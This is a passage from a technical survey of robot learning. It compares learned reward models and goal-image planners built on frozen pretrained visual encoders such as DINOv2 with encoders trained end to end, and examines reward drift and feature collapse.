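so the last frame was worth 1 and a frame 100 steps earlier about 0.37. Every frame of a failed attempt was worth 0. They then trained linear probes to predict these values from frozen features.

| Frozen features | R², tasks seen in training | R², new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| π0.5 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| DINOv2 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| CLIP | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Random projection | 0.56 | 0.39 |
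| π0 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Robot's own joint and gripper state | 0.20 | 0.11 |

DINOv2 and CLIP came close to the two best robot policies, so most of this information does not depend on action training. The random projection also did surprisingly well, which means much of the target is easy to predict on this dataset. Zhang and colleagues suggest that π0 is an exception because specialising in actions removed the information from its features, but π0 and π0.5 differ in too many ways to be sure.

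A probe could predict success from the task's difficulty or the time elapsed, so the team compared pairs of frames from the same task and time step. The π0.5 probes ranked the more promising frame higher in about 92% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

They then used a probe to choose actions. At each decision, π0.5 generated 16 action sequences, and the simulator ran the first five actions of each. If any run completed the task, the program chose among the successful ones by probe score. Otherwise it chose by the sum of the probe score and the simulator's reward, both put on a common scale. On a task that required pushing a plate, the success rate rose from 26.7% with the policy's ordinary output to 44.3%. Choosing among the 16 sequences at random gave 33.7%, so 7 of the 17.6 points came from sampling more widely. The other 10.6 points can't be credited to the probe alone, because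 the selection also used the simulator's success check and reward.

On a task with a wine rack, success rose from 35.7% to 44.0%, compared with 36.0% for random choice. On opening a middle drawer, success rose by less than one percentage point. The method also took more than 20 times as long as running the policy normally, and a real robot cannot try 16 possible continuations and then return to the state it started from.

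These probes are far from a general reward. On another benchmark, RoboTwin, probes on π0.5's vision features had an R² of 0.87 on familiar tasks and −0.85 on new ones, which is worse than guessing the average. Changing the instruction for the same image also had little consistent effect on the scores. In one test, the probe scored the correct instruction above the wrong one only 53.7% of the time. A robot trained on such a reward might get almost as much credit for completing the wrong task. Zhang and colleagues did not train a policy on the probe scores, so we don't know how easily a learning robot could exploit them.

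### A small trained encoder on frozen video features

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, put more trainable machinery on top of frozen features and did use the result for reinforcement learning. Their system, DiTaR, starts with the frozen encoder of the video generator Wan, which compresses short clips. Two small encoders learn to divide its output into information about the task and everything else:

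1. The first small encoder and a decoder learn to reconstruct the end of a clip from its beginning. The decoder also receives the written instruction, so this encoder mainly has to supply what the instruction leaves out, such as the camera angle and background.
2. Training then freezes both parts and removes the instruction from the decoder. A second small encoder has to supply the missing information from the video, and its output becomes the task features.

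A further network learns to predict the task features from the preceding frames and the instruction. With e_t for its average squared error at step t, the reward is

reward = exp(−e_t) − exp(−e_{t−4})

The reward is positive when the robot's movements fit the learned pattern of the task better than they did four steps earlier. If the error falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the reward is 0.82 − 0.61 = 0.21. All these networks stay fixed during policy learning. The robot also receives the simulator's reward for completing the task and a bonus for exploring.

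| Reward added to the simulator's | MetaWorld, 12 tasks | ManiSkill, 4 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8% | 74.6% |
| ReWiND | 65.2% | 55.0% |
| DiTaR | 94.3% | 87.5% |

ReWiND estimates progress from generic pretrained features. On ManiSkill, another set of simulated manipulation tasks, adding its reward was worse than adding none.

DiTaR's advantage comes largely from the small task encoder. When Li and colleagues replaced it with an encoder trained only to reconstruct video, MetaWorld success fell to 67.2%. The large encoder underneath was frozen in both versions. Like Hu and colleagues' finding with MAE, another encoder trained by reconstruction, this result shows that features good enough to rebuild an image can still make a poor reward.

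DiTaR's reward was also less sensitive than ReWiND's to irrelevant changes. Turning the camera by 8 degrees in MetaWorld videos changed DiTaR's reward by 28% and ReWiND's by 55%. On real videos, the changes were 4% and 30%. Moving the camera can therefore change the reward for the same behaviour even when every weight is fixed.

In a real-arm experiment, Li and colleagues used each reward model to label the same 150 demonstrations and trained a policy on each labelled set. The policy succeeded in 83.3% of trials with DiTaR's rewards and 43.3% with ReWiND's. Only the rewards differed, so the gap is good evidence of their relative quality, though it comes from three tasks with 10 trials each.

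In the simulated experiments, DiTaR still needed the simulator to report success, and its pretraining included some videos from both benchmarks. Li and colleagues kept the Wan encoder frozen throughout, and their results show that a small trained module can turn frozen features into a useful reward. Fine-tuning the encoder beforehand, as the LIV team did with CLIP, might have produced a better reward.

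## Reward encoders that change while the policy learns

LIV, DiTaR and the other reward models above were fixed before the robot began practising. But a robot can also compute its reward with an encoder that is still learning, sometimes the same one that supplies the policy's input. The reward may then drift at any point in training, and if the encoder collapses, the robot could be left with no useful reward.

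### A delayed copy of the policy's encoder

*Watch and Match* (Haldar, Mathur and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROT (Regularized Optimal Transport). Its reward measures how closely an attempt matches a demonstration, using optimal transport on features from the policy's own encoder. The encoder and policy first learn by behaviour cloning. The robot then practises with this reward, while an extra loss keeps the policy close to the cloned one as long as the critic rates the cloned policy's actions above the current policy's.

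Reinforcement learning keeps changing the encoder, so the reward computed from it drifts. A critic trained on the old rewards then has the wrong values.

ROT therefore computes its rewards with a target encoder, a second copy of the encoder that lags behind the first. Haldar and colleagues took the idea from Cohen, Amos and colleagues, in *Imitation Learning from Pixel Observations for Continuous Control*. ROT's listed settings replace the copy with the current encoder every 20,000 steps. The reward formula stays fixed between replacements and jumps at each one. The main text instead describes a moving average:

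copy ← (1 − τ) · copy + τ · current encoder

With a small τ, the copy moves slightly at every update, so the reward drifts slowly instead of jumping.

Both versions slow the drift but don't stop it. ROT also stores each reward with the attempt that produced it in a memory that holds 150,000 steps. ROT replaces the encoder every 20,000 steps, so a full memory contains rewards from at least eight versions of the encoder, and the critic learns from all of them at once.

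Haldar and colleagues tested removing or replacing several parts of ROT, but not the target encoder, so their results don't show how much it helps. In their real-robot experiments, the reward encoder may not have changed at all during practice. An hour of practice came to about 6,000 steps, less than a third of the listed update interval, so if the team used that interval on the robot, the encoder stayed fixed after behaviour cloning. ROT succeeded in 90.1% of trials over 14 tasks, with one demonstration per task, compared with 36.1% for the cloned policy. These results look more like evidence for a fixed reward encoder than for a slowly changing one.

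The simulated runs lasted 1 to 2 million steps, enough for 50 to 100 replacements. ROT still learned faster than earlier methods on most of the 20 tasks, so a reward that changes occasionally can work.

Haldar and colleagues also tried an adversarial reward with the same pretraining and extra loss. In adversarial imitation, a discriminator network learns to distinguish demonstrations from the robot's attempts, and the robot gets a higher reward when its attempts resemble demonstrations. The discriminator must keep learning as the robot improves, so the reward keeps changing. This version succeeded in only 14.6% of the real trials, which they attribute to slow learning at the start of training. The result fits their concern about changing rewards, but the two rewards also work differently, and an hour may have been too short to train a discriminator.

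### Fixing the encoder after behaviour cloning

FISH, a later method from the same group, drops the moving copy. In *Teach a Robot to FISH*, Haldar, Pari and colleagues (2023) trained an encoder by behaviour cloning on one to three demonstrations, then froze it to keep the optimal-transport reward from changing. A simple base policy proposes each movement, and reinforcement learning trains a second policy to add corrections. The team compared this design on real robots with one in which the encoder kept learning, running 10 trials per result.

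| Encoder during practice | Correction policy receives the base action | Flip a bagel | Pick up a dollar bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Yes | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Still learning | Yes | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Fixed | No | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Fine-tuning the encoder made no difference on the bagel task but led to eight fewer successes in ten trials on the dollar-bill task. That drop is too large to be explained by chance variation between trials, though another training run might have given a different result. Performance on the dollar-bill task also seems fragile, since withholding the base action from the correction policy lowered success almost as much.

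The encoder supplies both the reward and the correction policy's input, so either could have caused the failure. The base policy probably didn't cause it, because for the dollar bill it replays the recorded movements without using the image, and changes to the encoder cannot affect it. The team could have tested which of the other two was responsible by keeping a fixed copy of the encoder for the reward and letting the policy's copy learn.

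### Stopping the updates partway

Sonwa, Hansen and Belilovsky (2023), in *Imitation from Observation With Bootstrapped Contrastive Learning*, gave the reward its own encoder. Their method, BootIfOL, processes each image with one network and the sequence of images so far with another, f. For the robot's images o₀ to o_t and an expert's images e₀ to e_t, the reward is

r_t = −‖f(o₀, …, o_t) − f(e₀, …, e_t)‖

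The policy has a separate image encoder, so changes to the reward's encoder leave the policy's input alone. No control objective trains the reward's encoder, either. It learns from several losses that need no reward, including reconstructing images and predicting later frames. The one that most directly shapes the distances is a contrastive loss:

loss = −log[h(z, z₊) / (h(z, z₊) + Σ h(z, z₋))], where h(u, v) = exp(cos(u, v) / τ)

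If z represents an expert video, z₊ represents another expert video and each z₋ represents a video of the robot. The loss falls as the representations of expert videos become more similar to each other and less similar to those of the robot videos.

Before practice begins, the non-expert videos show only random movements. An encoder trained on them has had no examples of half-competent attempts, so its distances may not distinguish a promising attempt from a poor one. BootIfOL therefore adds the robot's new attempts to these videos during practice and updates the encoder every 50 steps. In a simulated task where an arm reaches for a target, Sonwa and colleagues stopped these updates at different times but always trained the policy for 1.55 million steps.

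The robot learned nothing without updates during practice. Results improved as the updates continued longer, and the robot came close to the expert's score when they stopped after 375,000 steps. When the updates never stopped, the policy improved and then collapsed.

Sonwa and colleagues attribute the late failure to a reward that became brittle as the encoding changed. The contrastive loss may explain why. Once the robot performs as well as the expert, its videos look like the expert's, but the loss still pushes them away from the expert's in feature space. Suppose a good attempt is 0.1 from the expert's video in that space, so its reward is −0.1. If further training moves the same good attempt to a distance of 1, its reward falls to −1.

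Drift seems to have done harm here even though the reward's encoder was not trained on any control objective and the policy's own input was unaffected. The policy collapsed, but Sonwa and colleagues did not report whether the features of different images became alike.

Stopping the updates is a simple compromise, but the right moment is hard to find without a separate measure of success. The team compared stopping times using the simulator's true score, which a robot with only a learned reward doesn't have. Results with the 375,000-step limit also varied widely between tasks. On a scale where random movement scores 0 and the expert scores 1, BootIfOL reached 0.99 on the reaching task and 0.74 on making a one-legged robot stand, but only 0.06 on making a two-legged robot run.

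### Learning the encoder by prediction alone

MPAIL2 is the clearest test of control gradients in a reward's encoder (Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues, 2026, *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*). It starts with random weights and trains an encoder, a dynamics model, a reward, a value function and a policy together while the robot practises. The robot receives 10 to 15 demonstrations per real task, without the demonstrator's actions, and no reward from a person or simulator.

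The encoder turns the camera images and joint readings at step t into features z_t. Starting from these, the dynamics model uses the robot's recorded actions to predict the features of the next seven steps, ẑ_{t+1} to ẑ_{t+7}. The encoder and dynamics model learn only from the error in these predictions:

loss = Σ_k 0.95^k · ‖ẑ_{t+k} − sg(z_{t+k})‖²

where sg is the stop-gradient. A separate reward network r(z, z′) scores the change from one set of features to the next. It learns to maximise

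average r on demonstrations − average r on the robot's data − 0.1 × average of (‖slope of r‖ − 1)²

The last term is a gradient penalty, which keeps the reward from changing too steeply with its input. To act, the robot samples many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and follows those with the highest predicted reward and value.

TD-MPC2, the planning method that Srivastava and colleagues paired with DINOv2, also trains its encoder with reward and value losses. Han and colleagues argue that this design assumes a known, fixed reward. In MPAIL2, the reward keeps changing because it has to separate demonstrations from the attempts of an improving robot. Features shaped by the reward would have to keep changing with it.

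Training the encoder only on prediction also limits how the reward can separate the two groups. If the demonstrations had a slightly different shadow, an encoder trained by the reward could learn to emphasise it because that would make the demonstrations easy to identify, but the robot would learn nothing useful from such a reward. A prediction loss does not train the encoder to single out that difference.

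On a real robot, MPAIL2 learned to pick up and place a block in under 40 minutes. Its best checkpoint succeeded 82% of the time and its last 68%. Behaviour cloning succeeded 12% of the time, even though it also had the demonstrator's actions. On a block-pushing task, MPAIL2's success rate was 100% at the best checkpoint and 62% at the last, so performance can still drop late in training. Choosing the best checkpoint required success labels that the robot did not have.

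### What happened when control gradients reached the encoder

Han and colleagues then let the reward and value losses train the encoder too, in a simulated version of the pushing task. At every update they rescaled the gradient from these losses to match the size of the prediction gradient, so that neither dominated.

In four of the five runs with control gradients, the features of the demonstrations shrank almost to a single point for part of training, which never happened with ordinary MPAIL2. The five runs averaged 100 successes during training, compared with 244 for ordinary MPAIL2. The three that stayed collapsed longest barely succeeded at all, so the other two must have averaged roughly 250, about as many as ordinary MPAIL2. The control gradients therefore seem to have reduced successes mainly by causing the features to collapse.

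This is collapse in the strict sense. The team measured how widely the demonstrations' features spread within a batch and counted a spread below 0.1 as collapse.

A reward network, like a policy head, can compensate when a feature changes scale. But if every image has the same features, the network must give a demonstration and a failed attempt the same score. The difference between the two averages in its objective is then zero, whatever its weights are. Every sequence of actions also gets the same score, so the planner can't use the reward to choose between them.

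Near-collapse is almost as bad, because the gradient penalty discourages the network from becoming steep enough to amplify small differences between inputs. If the slope of the reward is about 1, two inputs 0.01 apart can differ in reward by only about 0.01.

It is less clear why the features shrank. A constant encoder makes the prediction loss zero, and if the reward is also constant, a constant value estimate is exactly right. The reward loss should work against a complete collapse, however, because it favours features that keep demonstrations and the robot's data apart. Han and colleagues let both losses update the encoder together, so we can't tell from their experiment which one caused the problem. The rescaling may also have contributed, because it keeps the control gradient from fading as its loss falls, whereas adding the losses with fixed weights would let it fade.

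The experiment also covers only one simulated task, but the collapse appeared in most runs and never in the comparison. This is good evidence that these gradients can destroy a reward's feature space.

Ordinary MPAIL2 also avoided collapse on real data. A single direction accounted for about half of the variation in its features early in training, but less than a fifth later. Han and colleagues credit the stop-gradient, the multi-step predictions, a low learning rate for the encoder and a final layer that keeps the features at a standard scale. *Visual Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Variational Models* had earlier reported that a learned predictive model also made adversarial training more stable by enabling on-policy learning, in which the robot learns from the behaviour of its current policy.

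### Measuring how fast a reward drifts

A robot's average reward is a poor measure of drift, because it also changes when the robot behaves differently. Han and colleagues removed this problem by scoring one fixed set of recorded transitions throughout training:

1. Save the encoder and reward network every 25 training iterations.
2. Score the same transitions with each saved version.
3. Rank the transitions by score and compute the rank correlation between neighbouring versions.
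4. Subtract the correlation from 1.

The result is 0 if the ranking has not changed and 1 if the two rankings are unrelated. In ordinary MPAIL2, the reward changed quickly at first and then settled.

The measure uses ranks, so it misses changes of scale, such as doubling both *a* and *b* in the toy encoder, even though these changes make a critic's old values wrong. It also combines changes in the encoder with changes in the reward network. Han and colleagues did not apply it to the version with control gradients, so it is unknown how much those gradients added to the drift.

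A reward that starts with random weights has to change to become useful, so the team also compared each saved reward with the true score on 30 fixed episodes. The agreement did not fall late in training, which suggests that the later changes did not make the reward worse.

Drift still hurt the policy, which learns gradually and lagged behind the current reward. The faster the reward changed, the further the policy fell behind the best available plan. The planner was less affected because it searches for new actions under the latest reward at every step. After 100 iterations, the robot succeeded 48% of the time with the planner and 22% with the policy alone. After 500 iterations, when the reward had settled, it succeeded 34% of the time with the planner and 63% with the policy alone. Planning seems to help only while the reward is changing.

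They also applied a common check of rewards on a real robot, correlating each episode's average reward with the block's final distance from the goal. The correlation was strong after training, but reward networks with random weights gave correlations of similar size, because almost any function of the image changes when the block moves. Training mainly corrected the sign, so that the reward was higher when the block was closer to the goal. A strong correlation is therefore little evidence that a reward is good without an untrained network for comparison.

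### When the critic's gradient was essential

*Visually Robust Adversarial Imitation Learning from Videos with Contrastive Learning* (Giammarino, Queeney and Paschalidis, 2024) introduces C-LAIfO, a method that imitates an expert from videos filmed under different lighting or with different colours. The policy, critic and discriminator share one encoder, which learns from the critic's loss and a contrastive loss. When the researchers blocked the critic's gradient from reaching the encoder, C-LAIfO failed even with the mildest change in lighting.

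The critic trains the encoder by reducing

(Q(z, a) − sg(y))², where y = r(z, z′) + γ · Q(z′, a′)

The reward is r = −log(1 − D(z, z′)), where D is the discriminator's estimated probability that a transition came from the expert. The stop-gradient on y prevents the encoder from reducing the loss by changing the reward. The discriminator's own loss does not train the encoder either. In MPAIL2's ablation, by contrast, the reward loss trained the encoder directly.

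C-LAIfO's other encoder loss also differs from MPAIL2's. C-LAIfO makes two altered versions of each short image sequence, for example with different brightness, and trains the encoder to match each version with its partner among all the others in the batch. With 256 sequences, there are 511 candidates for each match. If the encoder collapsed, every candidate would have the same features and the loss would be log 511, or about 6.2. The loss falls to about 5.2 when a version's features match its partner's exactly and are unrelated to the rest. Collapse therefore raises this loss, whereas it reduces MPAIL2's prediction loss to zero.

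| | MPAIL2 with control gradients | C-LAIfO |
|---|---|---|
| Control losses that train the encoder | Reward and value | Value |
| Other loss on the encoder | Predicting future features | Matching altered images |
| Effect of collapse on the other loss | Falls to zero | Rises |
| Effect of the control gradients | Fewer than half as many successes | Needed for success |

Blocking the critic's gradient also removes different information in the two systems. Without it, MPAIL2's encoder still has to represent whatever helps the dynamics model predict the result of an action, such as the position of the gripper and block. C-LAIfO's contrastive loss doesn't involve actions, so an encoder trained on it alone could match two versions of an image by the background or another detail irrelevant to the task. C-LAIfO's encoder therefore learns what matters for behaviour only from the critic's loss.

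One of Han and colleagues' baselines makes it less likely that the critic's loss caused the collapse. The baseline used an adversarial reward but no dynamics model or planner, and only the critic's loss trained its encoder. On the simulated pushing task from images, it reached 59% success by the end of training, against 73% for MPAIL2. It learned much more slowly and never succeeded on a real robot, but evidently a critic's gradient can produce a usable encoder for an adversarial reward. The collapse may have come from the reward loss, or from combining control losses with a prediction loss that a constant encoder satisfies.

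Two experiments would help settle the question. One would repeat Han and colleagues' ablation with the value gradient, but not the reward gradient, updating the encoder. The other would train C-LAIfO's encoder with the discriminator's gradient as well. Giammarino and colleagues also did not measure drift. Their reward must have changed as the critic reshaped the features, so their success shows only that the policy could tolerate the change.

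### What remains untested for pretrained encoders

Because MPAIL2 has no pretrained encoder, its collapse shows that control gradients can collapse a feature space shared with a reward, but not whether they would do the same to DINOv2 or CLIP. Pretrained features already vary between images, which might help them resist collapse. In the imitation experiments by Liang and colleagues, fine-tuning made some encoders' features less varied without collapsing them, but an imitation loss is a steadier signal than a reward that is still being learned. Han and colleagues leave the use of pretrained models as an open problem.

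They reused an encoder between related tasks. After the robot had learned to push a block one way, they kept the weights and trained it to push the other way. It reached its best performance, 90%, in 60 episodes, whereas training from scratch took 140 episodes to reach 88%. Transferring only the encoder and dynamics model worked about as well as transferring everything. The encoder kept learning on the new task, so an encoder with useful weights can keep changing under a learned reward without ruining that reward. However, only the prediction loss changed the encoder, and the robot and objects were the same in both tasks.

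Sonwa and colleagues did use a general pretrained network in a reward that changed during practice. In one version of BootIfOL, they replaced the image encoder with a frozen EfficientNet pretrained on ImageNet, while a small network on top and the sequence encoder continued to learn. On the same scale from random movement to expert, the score rose from 0 to 0.70 for pressing a button and from 0.53 to 0.91 for closing a drawer, but stayed at 0.25 for sliding a plate. This version also used larger images, so the pretrained weights may not account for all of the improvement. The team did not try fine-tuning EfficientNet.

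Freezing a general encoder is not always enough for a robot to learn a task. In the bagel task, Haldar and colleagues replaced FISH's encoder, which was trained on the demonstrations, with frozen encoders pretrained on other images. The robot succeeded in 9 of 10 trials with the original encoder and 3 of 10 with MVP, but never with ImageNet or R3M features. The encoder also supplied the inputs to both policies, so the reward may not have been the main reason for the lower success rates.

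None of these studies uses a control objective to update a large pretrained encoder while it also computes the reward. FISH comes closest, because its encoder had already learned from demonstrations when reinforcement learning began to change it. A direct test would start with two copies of DINOv2, one for the policy and one for the reward, and either freeze or train each copy. Scoring the same set of transitions throughout training would measure how much the reward drifts, and measuring the spread of the features would reveal any collapse.

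## Planning toward a goal image: frozen DINOv2 against encoders trained end to end

A robot can also use distances between features without training the encoder on any control objective. It learns to predict how its actions change the features, then searches for actions that should bring them close to the features of a goal image. The distance to the goal replaces a reward, so whether it measures progress matters just as much. Researchers have built such planners on both frozen DINOv2 and encoders trained from random weights, and have tested them on the same tasks.

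### Searching for actions in feature space

The best-known frozen version comes from Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*. It learns from recorded movements, with no rewards. DINOv2 turns each image into 196 patch features of 384 numbers each, written together as z. A transformer with 19 million parameters, the predictor, learns to output the next features from the last few images and the action:

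prediction loss = ‖predictor(z_t, a_t) − z_{t+1}‖²

To reach a goal, the planner encodes the current image and the goal image. It then looks for the action sequence whose predicted final features ẑ_T have the lowest cost:

goal cost = ‖ẑ_T − z_goal‖²

The search usually follows the cross-entropy method:

1. Draw 300 random action sequences from a normal distribution.
2. Predict where each one leads and compute its goal cost.
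3. Keep the 30 cheapest sequences and fit a new normal distribution to them.
4. Repeat up to 30 times, then carry out the best plan or its first few actions, take a new image and plan again.

On Push-T, where a pusher has to move a T-shaped block into a given position, DINO-WM succeeded in 90% of trials. DreamerV3, trained on the same recordings without rewards, succeeded in 30%. DINO-WM's success rate fell to 44% when Zhou and colleagues gave the predictor only DINOv2's single summary vector for each image instead of keeping the patches separate.

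### Why joint training allows a constant encoder

Training the encoder together with the predictor allows the same shortcut as other self-prediction losses. The encoder can output the same vector c for every image, and the predictor can output c for every action. The prediction loss and the goal cost of every plan are then zero.

A less obvious solution is to encode only things that stay the same throughout an episode, such as the background. Prediction is again perfect, and images from different episodes may still have different features, but the features contain no information about what the robot did.

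Freezing the encoder rules out both solutions because the prediction targets can't change during training. This protection is lost if the targets come from trainable layers placed on top of the encoder. In *JEPA-Bisim*, Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026) trained a small encoder this way on frozen DINOv2 features and had to add a loss term to keep its output from becoming constant.

### PLDM's seven terms

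Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, trained the encoder and predictor together from random weights. Their method, PLDM, discourages collapse with several extra losses. The most direct one applies to each feature separately:

variance loss = max(0, γ − standard deviation across the batch)

With γ = 1, the penalty is 1 for a constant feature and 0 for a feature with a standard deviation of at least 1. A second term penalises correlations between features, which could otherwise all carry the same information. A third requires features to vary over time within an episode, which discourages encoding only the background. The remaining terms keep consecutive features similar and train a small network to recover the action from two consecutive sets of features.

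With the prediction loss, that makes six terms. The version that *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) used as a baseline has a seventh, which penalises correlations over time, so six weights need balancing. Maes and colleagues tried 256 settings on Push-T and used the best one for every task. That setting gave zero weight to the action-recovery term and the correlation penalty, so only five terms were active in their comparison. PLDM might have done better on the other tasks with separate tuning.

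In PLDM's own navigation experiments, Sobal and colleagues compared it with five methods that learn a policy from the same recordings. As the test mazes became less like the training mazes, only PLDM kept reaching the goal consistently. With good data in a single familiar environment, several of the policies did better. They were also about 100 times faster, taking 0.12 to 0.16 seconds for a 200-step episode, compared with 13.4 seconds for PLDM.

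### How LeWorldModel prevents collapse

LeWorldModel, published in March 2026, replaces all of PLDM's extra terms with one:

loss = prediction loss + λ · SIGReg

SIGReg comes from *LeJEPA* (2025), a paper on pretraining image encoders. SIGReg pushes the features toward a standard normal distribution in every direction. The paper proves that features with this distribution minimise the worst-case error on tasks unknown during pretraining.

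Testing directly whether vectors of 192 numbers follow a normal distribution is hard, so SIGReg tests many one-dimensional projections:

1. Encode a batch of images, giving one vector z_n for each.
2. Draw 1,024 random directions u of length 1.
3. For each direction, compute the projections h_n = z_n · u. Each image now has a single number.
4. Measure how far these numbers are from a standard normal distribution, using the Epps–Pulley statistic

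T = ∫ w(t) · |average of exp(i·t·h_n) − exp(−t²/2)|² dt

5. Average T over all the directions.

The first expression inside the bars is the characteristic function of the projections, which fully describes their distribution. The second is the characteristic function of a standard normal, and w(t) weights each value of t. If the projections in every direction are normal, then by the Cramér-Wold theorem the full vectors are normal too.

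If the encoder collapses and gives every image the same features, every h_n equals some constant h, and the average is exp(i·t·h), which has absolute value 1. Its distance from exp(−t²/2) is then at least 1 − exp(−t²/2) for any h, so the squared difference is at least about 0.15 at t = 1 and 0.75 at t = 2. A constant encoder therefore always incurs a penalty, while well-spread features can bring the penalty close to zero.

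LeWorldModel needs no stop-gradient and no slowly updated copy of the encoder. On Push-T, success stayed above 80% when the regulariser's weight, λ, was between 0.01 and 0.2, but fell sharply at 0.5, where the regulariser outweighed prediction. The regulariser, SIGReg, compares images across episodes at the same time step, so unlike PLDM it has no term that forces features to change within an episode. That is probably harmless when every episode has the same background, but could matter in recordings from many different rooms.

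### Success, size and speed

The usual comparison now uses four simulated tasks. In Two-Room, a dot has to pass through a door to reach a point in the other room. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to match a given pose. In Cube, a robot arm moves a cube. The fourth task is Push-T.

| Task | Random actions | PLDM | LeWorldModel | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 25% | 97% | 86% | 100% |
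| Reacher | 11% | 78% | 82% | 77% |
| Push-T | 2% | 78% | 96% | 92% |
| Cube | 46% | 62% | 68% | 73% |

In each row, the scores for LeWorldModel and DINO-WM come from a single study. Maes and colleagues supply the Push-T row. Oberweger, Schwingshackl and Murschitz (2026), in *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?*, supply the random scores and the Two-Room and Reacher comparisons. *Reperesentation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (2026) supplies the Cube comparison. The remaining PLDM scores come from *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) for Two-Room and Reacher and from *stable-worldmodel* (2026) for Cube.

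Small differences in this table are unreliable. Oberweger and colleagues ran the released LeWorldModel on Push-T and got 86%, ten points below the original result. That gap is larger than LeWorldModel's lead over DINO-WM. On Cube, DINO-WM reached 86% in *stable-worldmodel*'s tests, compared with 73% in the table. LeWorldModel's advantage over PLDM on Push-T and DINO-WM's advantage in Two-Room look more reliable.

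LeWorldModel needs much less computation than DINO-WM. It has 15 million parameters, about 5 million of them in the encoder, and represents an image with 192 numbers, compared with 75,264 for DINO-WM. It plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. When Maes and colleagues gave both planners the same amount of computation, LeWorldModel did clearly better on Push-T and Cube. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* also found that DINO-WM's lead on Cube depends on the compute setting. DINO-WM led by 6 points at the setting where both methods did best, but trailed by 2 at another where both did worse.

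In *Sparse Planning in Visual World Models via Cost Gradients*, Xu and Grefenstette (2026) sped up planning with frozen features by measuring how strongly each patch affects the goal cost and planning with only the most influential half. In a navigation task with a wall, this and a shorter search cut the time per step from 88.6 to about 17 seconds and raised success from 84.7% to 92.0%. But with a predictor that receives the action differently, choosing patches by their effect on the cost was no better than choosing them at random.

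### Where the frozen encoder still wins

DINO-WM's clearest win is in Two-Room, the simplest task. Maes and colleagues suspect that LeWorldModel does worse there because SIGReg spreads its features over 192 dimensions, although only a dot with two coordinates moves. Missing information can't explain the gap, because a linear probe recovered the dot's position from LeWorldModel's features with a correlation of 0.996, against 0.824 for DINO-WM's. DINO-WM still reached nearly every goal. As with MAE's features in the reward experiments, a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how well distances between features work.

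On Cube, the frozen features contain more of some kinds of detail. A nonlinear probe recovered the gripper's rotation with a correlation of 0.92 from DINOv2's features and 0.21 from LeWorldModel's. This difference may come from DINOv2's pretraining on a vast range of images or from the 196 vectors that DINO-WM keeps for each image. When both methods use one vector per image, the comparison on Push-T reverses. Frozen DINOv2 scored 44% with its summary vector, while LeWorldModel scored 86% to 96%. The tests were not identical, but the gap is large enough to suggest that an encoder trained on the task's own recordings can represent the information needed for planning with far fewer numbers.

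A different regulariser may remove the frozen encoder's remaining advantage. Oberweger and colleagues also tested Delta-JEPA, which trains end to end and prevents collapse by recovering the last five actions from the change in features, which would be impossible if the features never changed. Delta-JEPA scored 99.8% in Two-Room, 86.0% on Reacher, 94.2% on Push-T and 80.2% on Cube. Schwarzer and colleagues had earlier found that the same method prevented collapse on Atari games.

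All these comparisons are between a frozen pretrained encoder and one trained from scratch. None includes DINOv2 fine-tuned with a prediction loss and a regulariser, which would show whether the benefits of pretraining and of training on the task's recordings can be combined. *Beyond a single latent space* comes closest, with a variant that puts an adapter on a pretrained encoder. On Reacher, this variant was the best version of the paper's planner, but on Push-T it did worse than the version trained from scratch.

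### The choice of frozen encoder

DINOv2 may not be the best encoder to freeze. In *PhiJEPA* (November 2026), Yamada and Tsai compared six frozen encoders of similar size inside DINO-WM. They trained a new predictor for each encoder on Push-T and planned once per trial, with 150 trials per condition. They also tested the planners with the starting image blurred or the T-shaped block covered.

| Frozen encoder | Clear image | Mild blur | Strong blur | Block covered |
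|---|---|---|---|---|
| iBOT | 88% | 75% | 54% | 18% |
| LeJEPA | 86% | 57% | 3% | 29% |
| DSeq-JEPA | 82% | 65% | 18% | 28% |
| PhiJEPA | 80% | 81% | 40% | 33% |
| Simple I-JEPA | 77% | 49% | 6% | 33% |
| DINOv2 | 67% | 70% | 53% | 28% |

With clear images, the best and worst encoders are 21 points apart, a wider gap than between LeWorldModel and DINO-WM on any of the four tasks. DINOv2 came last, although it had learned from about 100 times as many images as the others, which all used ImageNet. Part of the reason may be that Yamada and Tsai trained each predictor for only 15 epochs. Zhou and colleagues trained theirs for 100 and reached 86% with a single plan and a smaller DINOv2. Yamada and Tsai also trained only one predictor per encoder, so the exact order is uncertain.

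With blur, LeJEPA falls from second place to last, and DINOv2 ends up almost level with iBOT. An encoder that does well on clear images could therefore be a bad choice for a robot whose camera shakes.

Every encoder did badly when the block was covered, but PhiJEPA can recover without retraining. During pretraining, a small network learned to predict the features of hidden patches. Yamada and Tsai kept this network and used it to fill in the covered patches, which raised PhiJEPA's success from 33% to 59%. With mild blur as well, success rose from 33% to 65%. The method needs the locations of the covered patches as input.

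A new background can also make planning with a frozen encoder less successful, because the encoder's features describe the background too. When Toso and colleagues changed the colours of a simulated maze or added moving dots, DINO-WM lost an average of 21.5% of its original success rate. They then trained a small encoder on top of the frozen DINOv2 to place scenes with similar dynamics close together, and there was no loss on average. An encoder trained entirely from scratch by the same method lost 29.4%.

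### Goals on the other side of a wall

Even with good features, the distance to the goal may not measure progress. In *Beyond a single latent space*, DINO-WM's success in Two-Room fell from 100% to 32% as the goals moved further away. Encoders trained end to end have the same problem. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), LeWorldModel succeeded in 84.0% of Two-Room trials when the goal was 25 steps away, but only 13.3% when it was 100 steps away. Replacing the feature distance with a learned estimate of progress, while keeping the same kind of search, raised success at 100 steps to 73.0%. Most of that failure therefore came from using feature distance as the goal measure rather than from bad predictions. For PLDM, the same replacement made little difference, with success going from 52.0% to 49.3%.

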